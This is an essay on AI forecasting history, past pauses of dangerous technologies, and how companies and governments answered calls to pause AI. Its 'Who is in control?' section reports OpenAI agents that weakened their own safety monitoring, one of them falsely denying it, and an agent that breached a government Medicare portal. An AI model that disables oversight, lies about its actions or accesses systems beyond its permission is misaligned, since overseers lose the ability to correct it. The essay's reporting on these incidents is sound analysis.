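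Epoch AI set a demanding test, and a model may fall short of the standard on every task while still doing much of the work well. But Good's definition is also demanding. It covers every intellectual activity, so his machine does not exist yet if people remain better at even one. The Future of Life Institute's looser definition covers only most cognitive tasks, and whether machines meet it is less clear and depends on which tasks one counts. Machines are now better than people at chess and, it seems, at solving some of the hardest well-defined problems in mathematics, but people are still better at deciding what is worth finding out and noticing when an answer is poor.

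### Who is in control?

By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June one agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data. The government learned of it only in September, and the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

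On October 20 OpenAI described two more cases of agents taking routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested the behavior might be harmless persistence at a task but admitted it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

These incidents bear out part of what Wiener feared, because an agent that weakens its own monitoring deprives people of some of the knowledge they need to correct it in time. An agent would do this even without a goal of gaining power if it treated monitoring as an obstacle to finishing its job.

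These cases are still a long way from a takeover. People choose which models to train and release, and give the agents their tasks. At Google DeepMind, where AI writes most of the production code, about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). OpenAI also found and published these cases itself, though nobody outside the company can say how many went unnoticed.

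However, the absence of a revolt is weaker evidence than it looks, because the gradual handover Kaczynski described would for a long time look like ordinary use of a good tool. To tell the two apart, one would need to know how often people overrule the machines and whether they could manage without them. The number of incidents is a poor measure of either.

### What the missed dates show

McCarthy and others who thought in 1972 that policy could wait were right that human-level machines were not close. Good's dates were wrong, so people had decades longer than he expected to discuss safeguards. But they wasted most of that time, and Michie could not even arrange a second conference.

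Forecasters can also underestimate progress. The mathematician Claude Shannon, whom Muehlhauser quotes, wrote in 1963 that prophecies are usually too conservative, because people extend the past in a straight line while technology tends to grow exponentially. In 2020 Conversable Economist described AI as still "a considerable distance" from handling the full range of human problems. Six years later that distance is much shorter, and AI is speeding up AI research. A government plan based on the ARC-AGI-3 scores of March 2026 would have been badly out of date by November.

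McCarthy avoided both errors in his 1972 letter to Michie by giving a range of five to 500 years. This was honest, and probably wiser than Good's forecast of 1978, but it didn't help anyone decide when to prepare. If nobody can forecast the date to within a few decades, a plan that starts when the machines are close needs some other way to tell that they are close.

Missed dates damage a warning's reputation. By the mid-1970s most researchers had learned to avoid bold forecasts, and Muehlhauser's dataset contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. Anyone who had based the case for caution on a machine arriving in 1978 lost the argument when that year passed. Wiener's warning didn't depend on a date, because it applied to any fast machine that acts on its own.

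### Did only the famous forecasts survive?

A few people made the absurd promises that early AI research is often remembered for. Muehlhauser found that the great majority of early publications in the field did not mention how soon human-level machines would arrive. Optimists may have had more reason to write about timing. His dataset of 65 forecasts is also narrow, since about 70 percent come from the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists in the 1990s, and one series of interviews.

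The 1972 poll is a useful check because its respondents had not volunteered a forecast. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that its 63 usable answers far outnumber the eleven other forecasts from before 1980 in the main dataset, and that their median was fifty years. Later surveys of researchers mostly had medians of thirty to forty years. The scientists of 1972 were therefore more cautious than their successors, though the poll offered only about five options and some people may have rounded up. A large minority was still optimistic, with 27 percent choosing twenty years or less, which does not fit AI Impacts' statement that almost everyone expected to wait more than twenty years.

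At least one famous forecast may never have been made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. The article also got Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald", and claimed that a Stanford robot could explore the Moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. It would be unfair to judge Minsky on this quote, especially when there are bold forecasts he did make. In 1967, for example, he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

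Many people doubted the optimists at the time. One chess expert, quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, recalled laughing at the chess forecast because he "knew too much about chess". At a panel in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky failed to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who admitted he was no expert on computers. Pierce told Minsky that his predictions were "nice bets" and asked how long everyone would have to wait. At the same panel, Shannon suggested that recognizing patterns and translating languages might take a different type of computer, in which no single component had a simple job that anyone could describe. Neural networks, which fit that description fairly well, later did both.

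The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most thorough early critique in 1965. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus was largely right about the methods of his day, and so do Armstrong and colleagues, who add that the experts who founded the field should have been more reliable than an outsider like him by any reasonable measure. Armstrong and colleagues also found no visible difference between experts' and other people's forecasts of when AI would arrive.

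But people tend to remember the skeptics who were right, just as they remember spectacular failures. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel ruled out machine intelligence. Muehlhauser found Taube's book so unpersuasive that he gave up after four chapters, and few people now cite Taube as a reason to distrust AI skeptics.

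## Has a technology ever been paused so that people could decide about it?

Scientists and governments have several times stopped work on a dangerous technology, mostly to decide how to continue safely. Of the four best-known attempts, only the renunciation of biological weapons settled what a technology was for, and the Soviet Union secretly broke that agreement.

| Case | What stopped | For how long | What people decided | Did it hold? |
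|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946 | Nothing | – | They failed to agree | – |
| Biological weapons, 1969–1972 | The American program, then by treaty all others | Indefinitely | Germs are for peaceful and defensive uses only | Not in the Soviet Union |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975 | Two types of experiment | Seven months | Safety rules for laboratories | Yes |
| Virus experiments, 2014–2017 | New federal funding in the United States | Three years | Extra review of risky proposals | Until a new pause in 2025 |

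### Atomic energy, 1946

The physicist Niels Bohr asked for international control of atomic energy before anyone had tested a bomb. In 1944 he urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating, to avoid an arms race after the war. Bohr thought he had made an impression on Roosevelt. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that Roosevelt mainly came away thinking Bohr might be a security risk.

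After Hiroshima, Bohr's idea became American policy. In March 1946 a group of experts that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer proposed a United Nations authority that would control all the raw materials for bombs and do all the dangerous work itself. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations.

Hardly anyone publicly disputed what atomic energy should be for. The General Assembly had already asked for plans to limit it to peaceful purposes and to eliminate atomic weapons. In his speech *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch called the problem "more of ethics than of physics".

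The two sides disagreed about whether control or disarmament should come first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs only after a system of control was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted countries to destroy their bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect and discuss enforcement afterward. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, understood why Moscow would refuse Baruch's terms. He said that the Soviet Union's only two cards were other countries' ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

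Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union paused its work on atomic bombs during the talks on the Baruch Plan. Stalin had launched a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In December 1946, ten countries on the United Nations commission voted for Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan failed because Moscow had a veto in the Security Council. The number of atomic bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

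Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet defenses. Leaders on both sides also worried too little about an arms race. Two of Roosevelt's science advisers had warned that other countries could catch up within four years, but General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

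The negotiators of 1946 agreed on a purpose but still failed, because that agreement did not settle who should disarm first or how to verify it.

### Biological weapons, 1969–1972

The United States gave up biological weapons on its own. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had campaigned against them for years, and in 1969 President Richard Nixon's government reviewed the country's program. Henry Kissinger, who would propose a presidential commission on AI almost fifty years later, oversaw the review as national security adviser. On November 25, Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons, never use any, and limit its research to defense.

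Countries began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. It allows or bans work according to its purpose, so a government may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to make a weapon. Reaching this decision did not require a long pause. Nixon's officials finished their review in about six months, and the United States halted its offensive biological weapons program afterward.

It helped that the Americans were giving up little. Germs act slowly and can infect the army that releases them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons. Officials also reasoned that a cheap way to kill large numbers of people would mostly benefit poorer countries.

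The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons program in history, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organization that outwardly made civilian drugs. Biopreparat confirmed Joy's worry that forbidden work can look legitimate. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, did not admit the truth until 1992.

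### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumors in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a younger scientist, telephoned him to object, and Berg postponed the experiment after consulting other colleagues. Fredrickson (1991) describes how the worry spread in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. By 1973 a new enzyme had made it easy to join genes from different organisms, and scientists at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers.

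The academy put Berg in charge. In July 1974 his committee published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues), asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics. The other would join genes from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The committee admitted that it was acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile work. Many protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium.

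In February 1975, about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, and agreed to end the pause on most recombinant DNA experiments, provided the precautions matched the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precautions. At the lowest, researchers had to wear laboratory coats and could not eat or smoke while they worked. The highest required airlocks, showers and filtered exhaust air. For risky experiments, scientists would also use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They continued to put off a few experiments, including any with genes from the most dangerous germs.

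The scientists planned to start with strict rules and relax them as they learned more, which they later did when no harm appeared. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model of dangerous and irreversible technologies, makes a general case for adapting limits in this way. People learn about a technology both by waiting and by using it, and holding back keeps open the option of stopping later. But it calls the 2023 letter on AI premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have since done no significant harm and people have learned a great deal from them. That record, like Samuel's twenty years without a catastrophe, is weak evidence about much more capable machines.

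Critics have long complained that Asilomar left out the wider ethical and social questions, and the record supports them. Berg chose the guests, nearly all experts in the field. David Baltimore, who opened the meeting, told them that hazards were more important to discuss than benefits, and set aside gene therapy and biological warfare. The conference statement is about containing organisms. On wider use, it says only that serious problems may arise when industry, medicine and agriculture use the technique on a large scale, and it does not consider which changes to living things people should want.

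The organizers' choice had some merit. They had three and a half days, and molecular biologists could agree on airlocks much more easily than on the future of human heredity. They also had no special right to settle that question for everyone else. But nobody else was preparing to settle it either, and leaving out biological warfare looks worse now because Soviet weapons scientists later used genetic engineering to make germs resistant to antibiotics, a type of experiment that Berg's committee had asked everyone to put off.

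The public became involved later. Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health during the dispute, describes about five years of hearings, lawsuits and angry town meetings. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT, and appointed a board of local residents, none of whom worked in the field, to study them. After months of hearing from experts on both sides, the board recommended letting the research proceed with a few extra precautions. It had shown that ordinary citizens could judge a difficult scientific question, but the city had asked it only whether the work would endanger public health.

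### Virus experiments, 2014–2017

In 2011 two research teams reported that they had altered a deadly bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Biologists call this gain-of-function research because it gives a virus a new ability. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. In 2014, after American government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox, another group of scientists called for a halt.

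On October 17, 2014, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. It asked scientists who already had funding to pause voluntarily. During the pause, government advisers held public meetings and consultants compared the risks with the benefits. Funding resumed on December 19, 2017, under a system in which officials examine the riskiest proposals one at a time. Among other things, they ask whether a safer experiment could answer the same question.

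This goes slightly further than Asilomar, since the reviewers have to consider whether the knowledge is worth the danger. But they judge each experiment separately, and nobody decided whether people should be making viruses more dangerous at all. In May 2025, after years of argument over whether covid came from a laboratory, President Trump ordered a new pause in federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind.

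A funding pause restricts only researchers who need that funding. The pause did not apply to privately funded laboratories, and a similar one would do little to AI companies, which pay for most of their own research.

### Does AI meet the conditions that helped?

In these cases, restraint was easier when there were few people to persuade, they trusted one another, they had little money to lose, others could see what they were doing, and the danger was easy to picture. None of these conditions guarantees success. The atomic negotiators failed even though only a few governments mattered and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima.

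A pause in AI would need the agreement of fairly few developers. Only a handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, can train the most capable models, which is fewer than the laboratories that joined the DNA moratorium. But governments controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe expect private companies to keep advancing AI whatever governments do.

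It is harder to say whether outsiders could detect forbidden work. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) contrasts atomic bombs, which are expensive to build and difficult to hide, with AI weapons, which will probably be cheap and easy to hide. That is true of a finished program, which anyone can copy, but training a leading model is more expensive and harder to hide. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, and the largest data centers use as much electricity as a city and are visible from space. But from outside, a data center looks the same whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

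Better methods will also make training easier to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. If that trend continued, a model that now takes 100,000 chips to train would take about 400 in five years (100,000 ÷ 3<sup>5</sup>). The proposed agreement would therefore restrict some research as well as hardware. This raises the same difficulty as Joy's relinquishment, because inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips.

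The greatest difference between Asilomar and a pause on AI today is money. In 1975 recombinant DNA had no practical applications yet. Herbert Boyer, who had signed Berg's letter, cofounded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Scientists with investors to answer to might have been slower to sign. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money. Several technology companies now each spend more than that every year, much of it on data centers for AI. A long pause would leave many of those data centers underused.

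The danger from AI is harder to picture than a mushroom cloud, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that it can seem subtle or fantastic, but many people already worry about it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polls from 2023 in which 61 percent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity and about 60 percent of respondents supported a six-month pause. The DNA moratorium did not follow a disaster either. Berg's colleagues did not need one because they were experts stopping their own experiments, whereas voters would have to persuade other people to stop.

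AI developers also have less reason to trust one another than Berg's colleagues did. Berg could telephone many of the people he needed to persuade, and they met at the same conferences every year. AI companies compete for customers and staff, and their governments regard each other as military rivals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) concludes that voluntary measures will not be enough, because the incentives to break them are too strong. The Soviet biological weapons program supports that conclusion.

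Rivals can still agree when each has something to gain. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, contrasts the Baruch Plan with the later Non-Proliferation Treaty. Moscow saw the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve American dominance. The treaty became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from more countries. By that reasoning, China is unlikely to accept a halt that leaves American companies permanently ahead.

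### Is restraint commoner than people remember?

In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people have held back from promising technologies far more often than we think. Governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. In the early 1990s the American military research agency DARPA ended a ten-year program to develop "machines that think". Maas says we overlook such cases because weapons that were never built are less memorable than those that exist and are mentioned mainly in footnotes.

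Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need much more analysis. People dropped some of these technologies because of cost, bureaucratic infighting or doubts that they would work. Maas finds real concern about risks, treaties or public opinion in only a few cases. Some explanations are also doubtful. He suggests that electric cars lost out after 1900 because buyers thought gasoline cars were more masculine, but the batteries of the time would have been reason enough.

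*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) focuses on valuable technologies that people slowed for reasons of safety or ethics. Its best example is probably the genetic modification and cloning of humans, which countries could gain from but have barely pursued, even without an explicit agreement. China imprisoned one of its own scientists for editing the genes of babies. Grace also describes how American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. She uses the ban to show that restraint is common, but it also shows that restraint can lead to deaths.

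AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* applies a stricter test, looking for cases in which somebody gave up substantial value because of harm that would mostly fall on others. Biological weapons may not qualify, since the countries that gave them up did not expect to gain much from them, and Grace concedes that they may not be useful.

Critics of comparing AI to nuclear weapons say that the weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI is useful almost everywhere. Zaidi and Dafoe add that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can reliably strike back after an attack, but there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. Maas concedes much of this. Many abandoned technologies needed years of work before they could earn money, belonged to a single institution or repelled the public, and he thinks these features are weaker or missing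 in AI.

Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where it fails. If inspections worked for uranium but would not for software, people need to know that before copying the nuclear treaties. This is a good defense of studying the precedents, but it gives no reason to expect AI to follow the successful ones.

### Would somebody else build it anyway?

People do not build everything they can, so the simplest form of the inevitability argument is false. A more careful version is that somebody will build any technology that promises a great military or commercial advantage. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, which supports this version. But far more countries could have built them, so it does not follow that any particular country must build such a technology.

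This is less comforting for AI, because a single machine that nobody could control might be enough for a takeover, and then it would not help much that most countries had held back. But even a temporary delay could help if people used it well. Grace criticizes treating any pause that cannot last forever as worthless. A country that slows down for ten years may lose its lead, but it may also learn how to control what it is building.

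The argument also assumes that building the machine first is worth it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models when a moratorium would serve a country's own interest, and finds that it does if losing control would do enough harm. Suppose a country would gain 100 from winning the race and has an even chance of winning, but there is a 10 percent chance that everyone loses control. Racing is then worth 50 minus a tenth of the harm from losing control. If that harm is more than 500, five times the value of winning, the country does better under a moratorium that others also keep.

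In practice, whether leaders pause a technology depends on how dangerous they believe it is to continue. In 1946, Stalin and most American officials preferred to keep building atomic bombs because they did not fear an arms race enough to stop. Leaders who thought an uncontrolled machine would destroy their own country along with everyone else's would have a reason to stop that Stalin did not. They would still need a way to check that their rivals had stopped.

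Beliefs can hold a technology back even when they are wrong. Maas notes that for centuries people in England did not build mechanized sawmills because they mistakenly thought Parliament had banned them. Beliefs can also speed a technology up. The historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, quoted in Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), point out that influential people's belief that technology drives history has consequences whether or not it is true. A company that expects its competitor to build a dangerous machine has a reason to build one first, and the competitor then has the same reason.

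## How have AI companies and governments answered calls to pause AI?

No leading AI company has publicly stopped training more powerful models because campaigners asked it to, and no government has imposed the moratorium they wanted. Companies have answered mainly with safety policies that they write themselves and can change. Governments have offered research money, hearings and, in 2026, a voluntary agreement. But when the warnings returned in 2014, hardly anyone was asking for a halt.

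### The warnings return

In May 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists, including Stuart Russell, revived the warning in *Stephen Hawking*, published in The Independent. They wrote that if a superior alien civilization announced it would arrive in a few decades, nobody would reply "call us when you get here", yet people were treating AI in roughly this way. They thought the short-term effects of AI would depend on who controlled it, and the long-term effects on whether anyone could control it.

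In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018) lists the warnings that followed. In October 2014 Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla, guessed that AI was humanity's biggest existential threat. In January 2015 Bill Gates of Microsoft wrote that he did not understand why some people were not concerned. The same month, many AI experts signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that described research on making AI robust and beneficial as "both important and timely". Musk gave the institute $10 million for such research.

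At the time, the institute opposed slowing AI down. It saw a race between the power of technology and people's wisdom in managing it, and thought the best way to win was to help that wisdom grow faster by funding safety research. In 2016 Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, quoted this view to the White House as a reason to leave developers alone.

Pueyo, an ecologist, complained that experts were treating superintelligence as a technical problem and keeping the public out of it. One of his examples is a 2009 report from the AAAI, the main professional association of AI researchers, which urged researchers to take the lead on moral and legal questions "and not leave it to others!" The complaint is less fair to Hawking and his coauthors, who wrote for newspaper readers and told them to ask themselves what they could do.

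Many AI researchers thought the public was worrying about the wrong thing. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, compared the fear of evil superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yampolskiy (2021) recalls in *AI Risk Skepticism* that the 2009 AAAI panel had also doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control.

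In 2016 the AAAI rejected Good's warning, telling the White House that nobody should curtail AI research "because of false perceptions of threat". In the same submission it warned, as Wiener had, that AI systems can make decisions faster than people can monitor them, and suggested that the government consider limiting their speed in some settings. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprints both passages.

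### The White House says it can wait

On October 12, 2016, Barack Obama's administration published a report on the future of AI. Its main conclusion about superintelligence, quoted in Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016), was that long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy". The administration agreed with private-sector experts that machines with general, human-level intelligence were at least decades away.

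It also argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and invest in research on the longer-term ones. This reasoning works if the only choice is between kinds of research, but not for a pause, which requires giving up a great deal and is worth it only if the danger is real.

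The report discussed how officials might notice that general AI was approaching. Researchers had suggested three signs: a system that could handle a broad range of loosely structured tasks, such as a robot that did all the housework; one method that replaced several separate ones; and a solution to specific problems such as transfer learning, in which a program applies what it learned in one area to another. Large language models had arguably shown the last two by 2023. But nobody had said what the government should do when a sign appeared, so no government action followed.

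Obama told *Wired* that if general AI came over three or five decades, "our kids, or our grandkids" could see it coming and figure it out. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin objected that the administration had underestimated AI and so made weak recommendations. Hibbard had argued since 2002 that the public should control AI's development democratically. Manuel Beltran, a respondent from the aircraft maker Boeing, also went beyond safety, telling the White House that the benefits of general AI were "dubious" and its consequences "ominous", but that nobody should impede narrower systems.

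### Musk and the governors

On July 15, 2017, Musk told a meeting of American governors that AI was a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization". He said governments usually regulate an industry after years of accidents and public anger, but waiting that long with AI would be too late. According to e-Discovery Team's transcript, *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, he said companies could not slow down by themselves because a company that did not build AI would expect its competitors to crush it, and its shareholders would ask why it was not moving faster. He concluded that regulators had to tell all the companies at once to "really pause and make sure this is safe".

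Higgins reports in *Arizona Governor Doug Ducey questions Musk over creation of new rules statement* that Ducey, the state's Republican governor, said he was surprised that Musk wanted regulations "before we know what we are dealing with". Musk had already partly answered this objection by proposing that the government first gain "insight" into the research and then make rules. Ducey also compared AI to methane. According to The Sociable, he argued that officials would have banned an invisible, odorless, explosive gas if asked beforehand, and people would have lost a very useful fuel.

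People can write a safety code after a gas explosion because there are survivors, but Musk worried that AI threatened the existence of civilization. The other governors mostly listened. KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* reports that John Hickenlooper of Colorado said you could have heard a pin drop.

In August 2026 Musk, who by then had his own AI company, proposed that rival companies review each other's new models for a week or two before release, with the government acting only if a company ignored a security problem. He told an interviewer that "competitors can keep each other honest", according to Fortune. Competitors have the skill to find faults in each other's models, and he doubts that officials do. But in 2017 he thought competition prevented companies from being careful, and he has not explained why it would now make them careful.

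### What the 2023 letter asked for

By March 2023 the Future of Life Institute no longer thought safety research alone would be enough. Its open letter said companies were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control. The letter called for an immediate pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, and if they did not pause, governments should impose a moratorium.

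The letter did not ask anyone to stop using existing systems, and it said other AI development could continue. It also did not specify how to measure whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size, so a competitor could not easily have known which systems the pause would cover.

In its letter, the Future of Life Institute asked about propaganda and jobs, but also whether people should build minds that might one day "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and risk losing control of civilization. But its condition for going ahead was confidence that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable, and it required shared protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also cited OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most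 advanced developers to limit the growth of computing power. The institute replied, "We agree. That point is now."

The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures. Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop modern neural networks, was among the first to sign, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

### Six months without a pause

Musk signed the letter too, and in July 2023 he announced a new AI company, xAI. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, which it hoped would compete with GPT-4. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. This may have amounted to a pause, but Altman had not agreed to the letter's terms, and nobody outside OpenAI could verify it.

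Company leaders were more willing to endorse warnings about AI than calls to pause it. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reported that in May the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority and ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement named no action to reduce the risk, which made it much easier for them to sign.

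The US Senate invited technology executives to a closed meeting on September 13. Senator Josh Hawley stayed away, calling it a "giant cocktail party for big tech". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said afterward that government had a role both in supporting innovation and in "building the right safeguards", according to Fortune (2023). Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal wanted a new authority to audit high-risk systems before licensing them. Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, opposed licenses, arguing that they would favor "large, well-funded incumbents", as Michigan Public (2023) reported. His objection applies less to a pause, which would restrain the biggest companies most.

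Anthropic came closest to accepting the idea of a pause. On September 19, as the six months were ending, it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each required. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer. Within a few months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks.

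A conditional pause has an advantage over a fixed one because it begins when there is a reason to stop and ends when that reason is gone. It also lets the company judge whether the condition holds. It is purely a pause for safety, so it did not address the letter's question about replacing ourselves.

### The 2025 statement

The institute's next appeal, on October 22, 2025, was much shorter. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public buy-in and scientific consensus on safety and control. It set no fixed period and no threshold tied to an existing model.

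Its signers rarely appear on the same list. They included Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Prince Harry, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and an adviser to the pope on AI also signed. The institute's website lists more than 134,000 signatures, over four times as many as on the 2023 letter.

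The scope of the proposed ban is not entirely clear. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes the companies' goal as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, whereas the press release says "most". A company whose AI reached the lower threshold but not the higher one would violate the ban only under the press release's wording.

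The institute also released a poll of Americans in which 64 percent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, 73 percent wanted robust regulation, and 5 percent supported the existing, unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That does not follow, because people who did not choose the status quo may have wanted only a few more rules, or had no opinion. In the results as Hardin reports them, 64 percent support the statement, which is still a clear majority.

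The leading companies kept going, and within a year OpenAI was aiming to automate AI research itself.

### Four reasons for not stopping

Critics made the *too-early argument* most often in 2016 and 2017, when the White House, the AAAI and Ducey all used versions of it. Yampolskiy replies that nobody knows how long it will take to make smarter-than-human machines safe, so there may be too little time even if they are far off. By the Senate meeting of 2023, the argument had become milder. Senator Todd Young said he wanted Congress to act, but not "more boldly or over-broadly than the circumstances require", according to Fortune. The argument is harder to make now that AI has proved famous theorems and is speeding up AI research.

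AI companies now make the *inevitability argument* too. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested in early 2026 that no single company could slow AI development without regulation. Their claim is narrower than Robert Fano's 1964 claim that nobody can ever stop such things. If it is true, it gives governments a reason to act, as Musk argued in 2017.

Others fear that a pause would do harm by letting a worse rival win, which differs from the objection that AI is inevitable and a pause would change nothing. Trump said he did not mind guardrails provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). Anthropic makes a similar argument about losing ground to careless companies.

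The argument that a careful company should stay in the AI race depends on how rivals respond to competition, which companies seldom discuss when they make it. Suppose the chance of disaster is 5 percent if a careful company builds the most powerful AI first and 15 percent if a careless rival does, and each is equally likely to win. The overall risk is 10 percent, and it rises to 15 percent if the careful company drops out, so staying in seems more responsible. But if competition from the careful company makes the rival hurry, raising the chance of disaster if the rival wins to 25 percent, the overall risk is 15 percent whether the careful company races or not.

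The last objection is that a pause would sacrifice too many benefits. Hagemann listed some for the White House in 2016, including earlier diagnosis of autism and medicines suited to a patient's genes. Several signers of the 2025 statement answered that people can have such benefits without superintelligence. The historian Yuval Noah Harari called superintelligence "completely unnecessary", and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt asked whether AI that cures diseases also needs to imitate humans.

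They are right about many tools, since a program that reads X-rays does not have to do anything else. But the systems that now prove theorems are general models, and much of their scientific value comes from the same abilities that make them useful for building better AI. A prohibition would probably delay some cures, though its supporters can argue that the delay is worth it.

### Anthropic drops its promise

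On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment to pause from its policy. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. It had found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that it was high either. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

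The company also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate". It had hoped that governments would join in once models became dangerous, but governments had come to care more about competitiveness and growth. It said one company might be unable to provide some safeguards alone. The research organization RAND had judged that protecting models from the most capable national spy agencies was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

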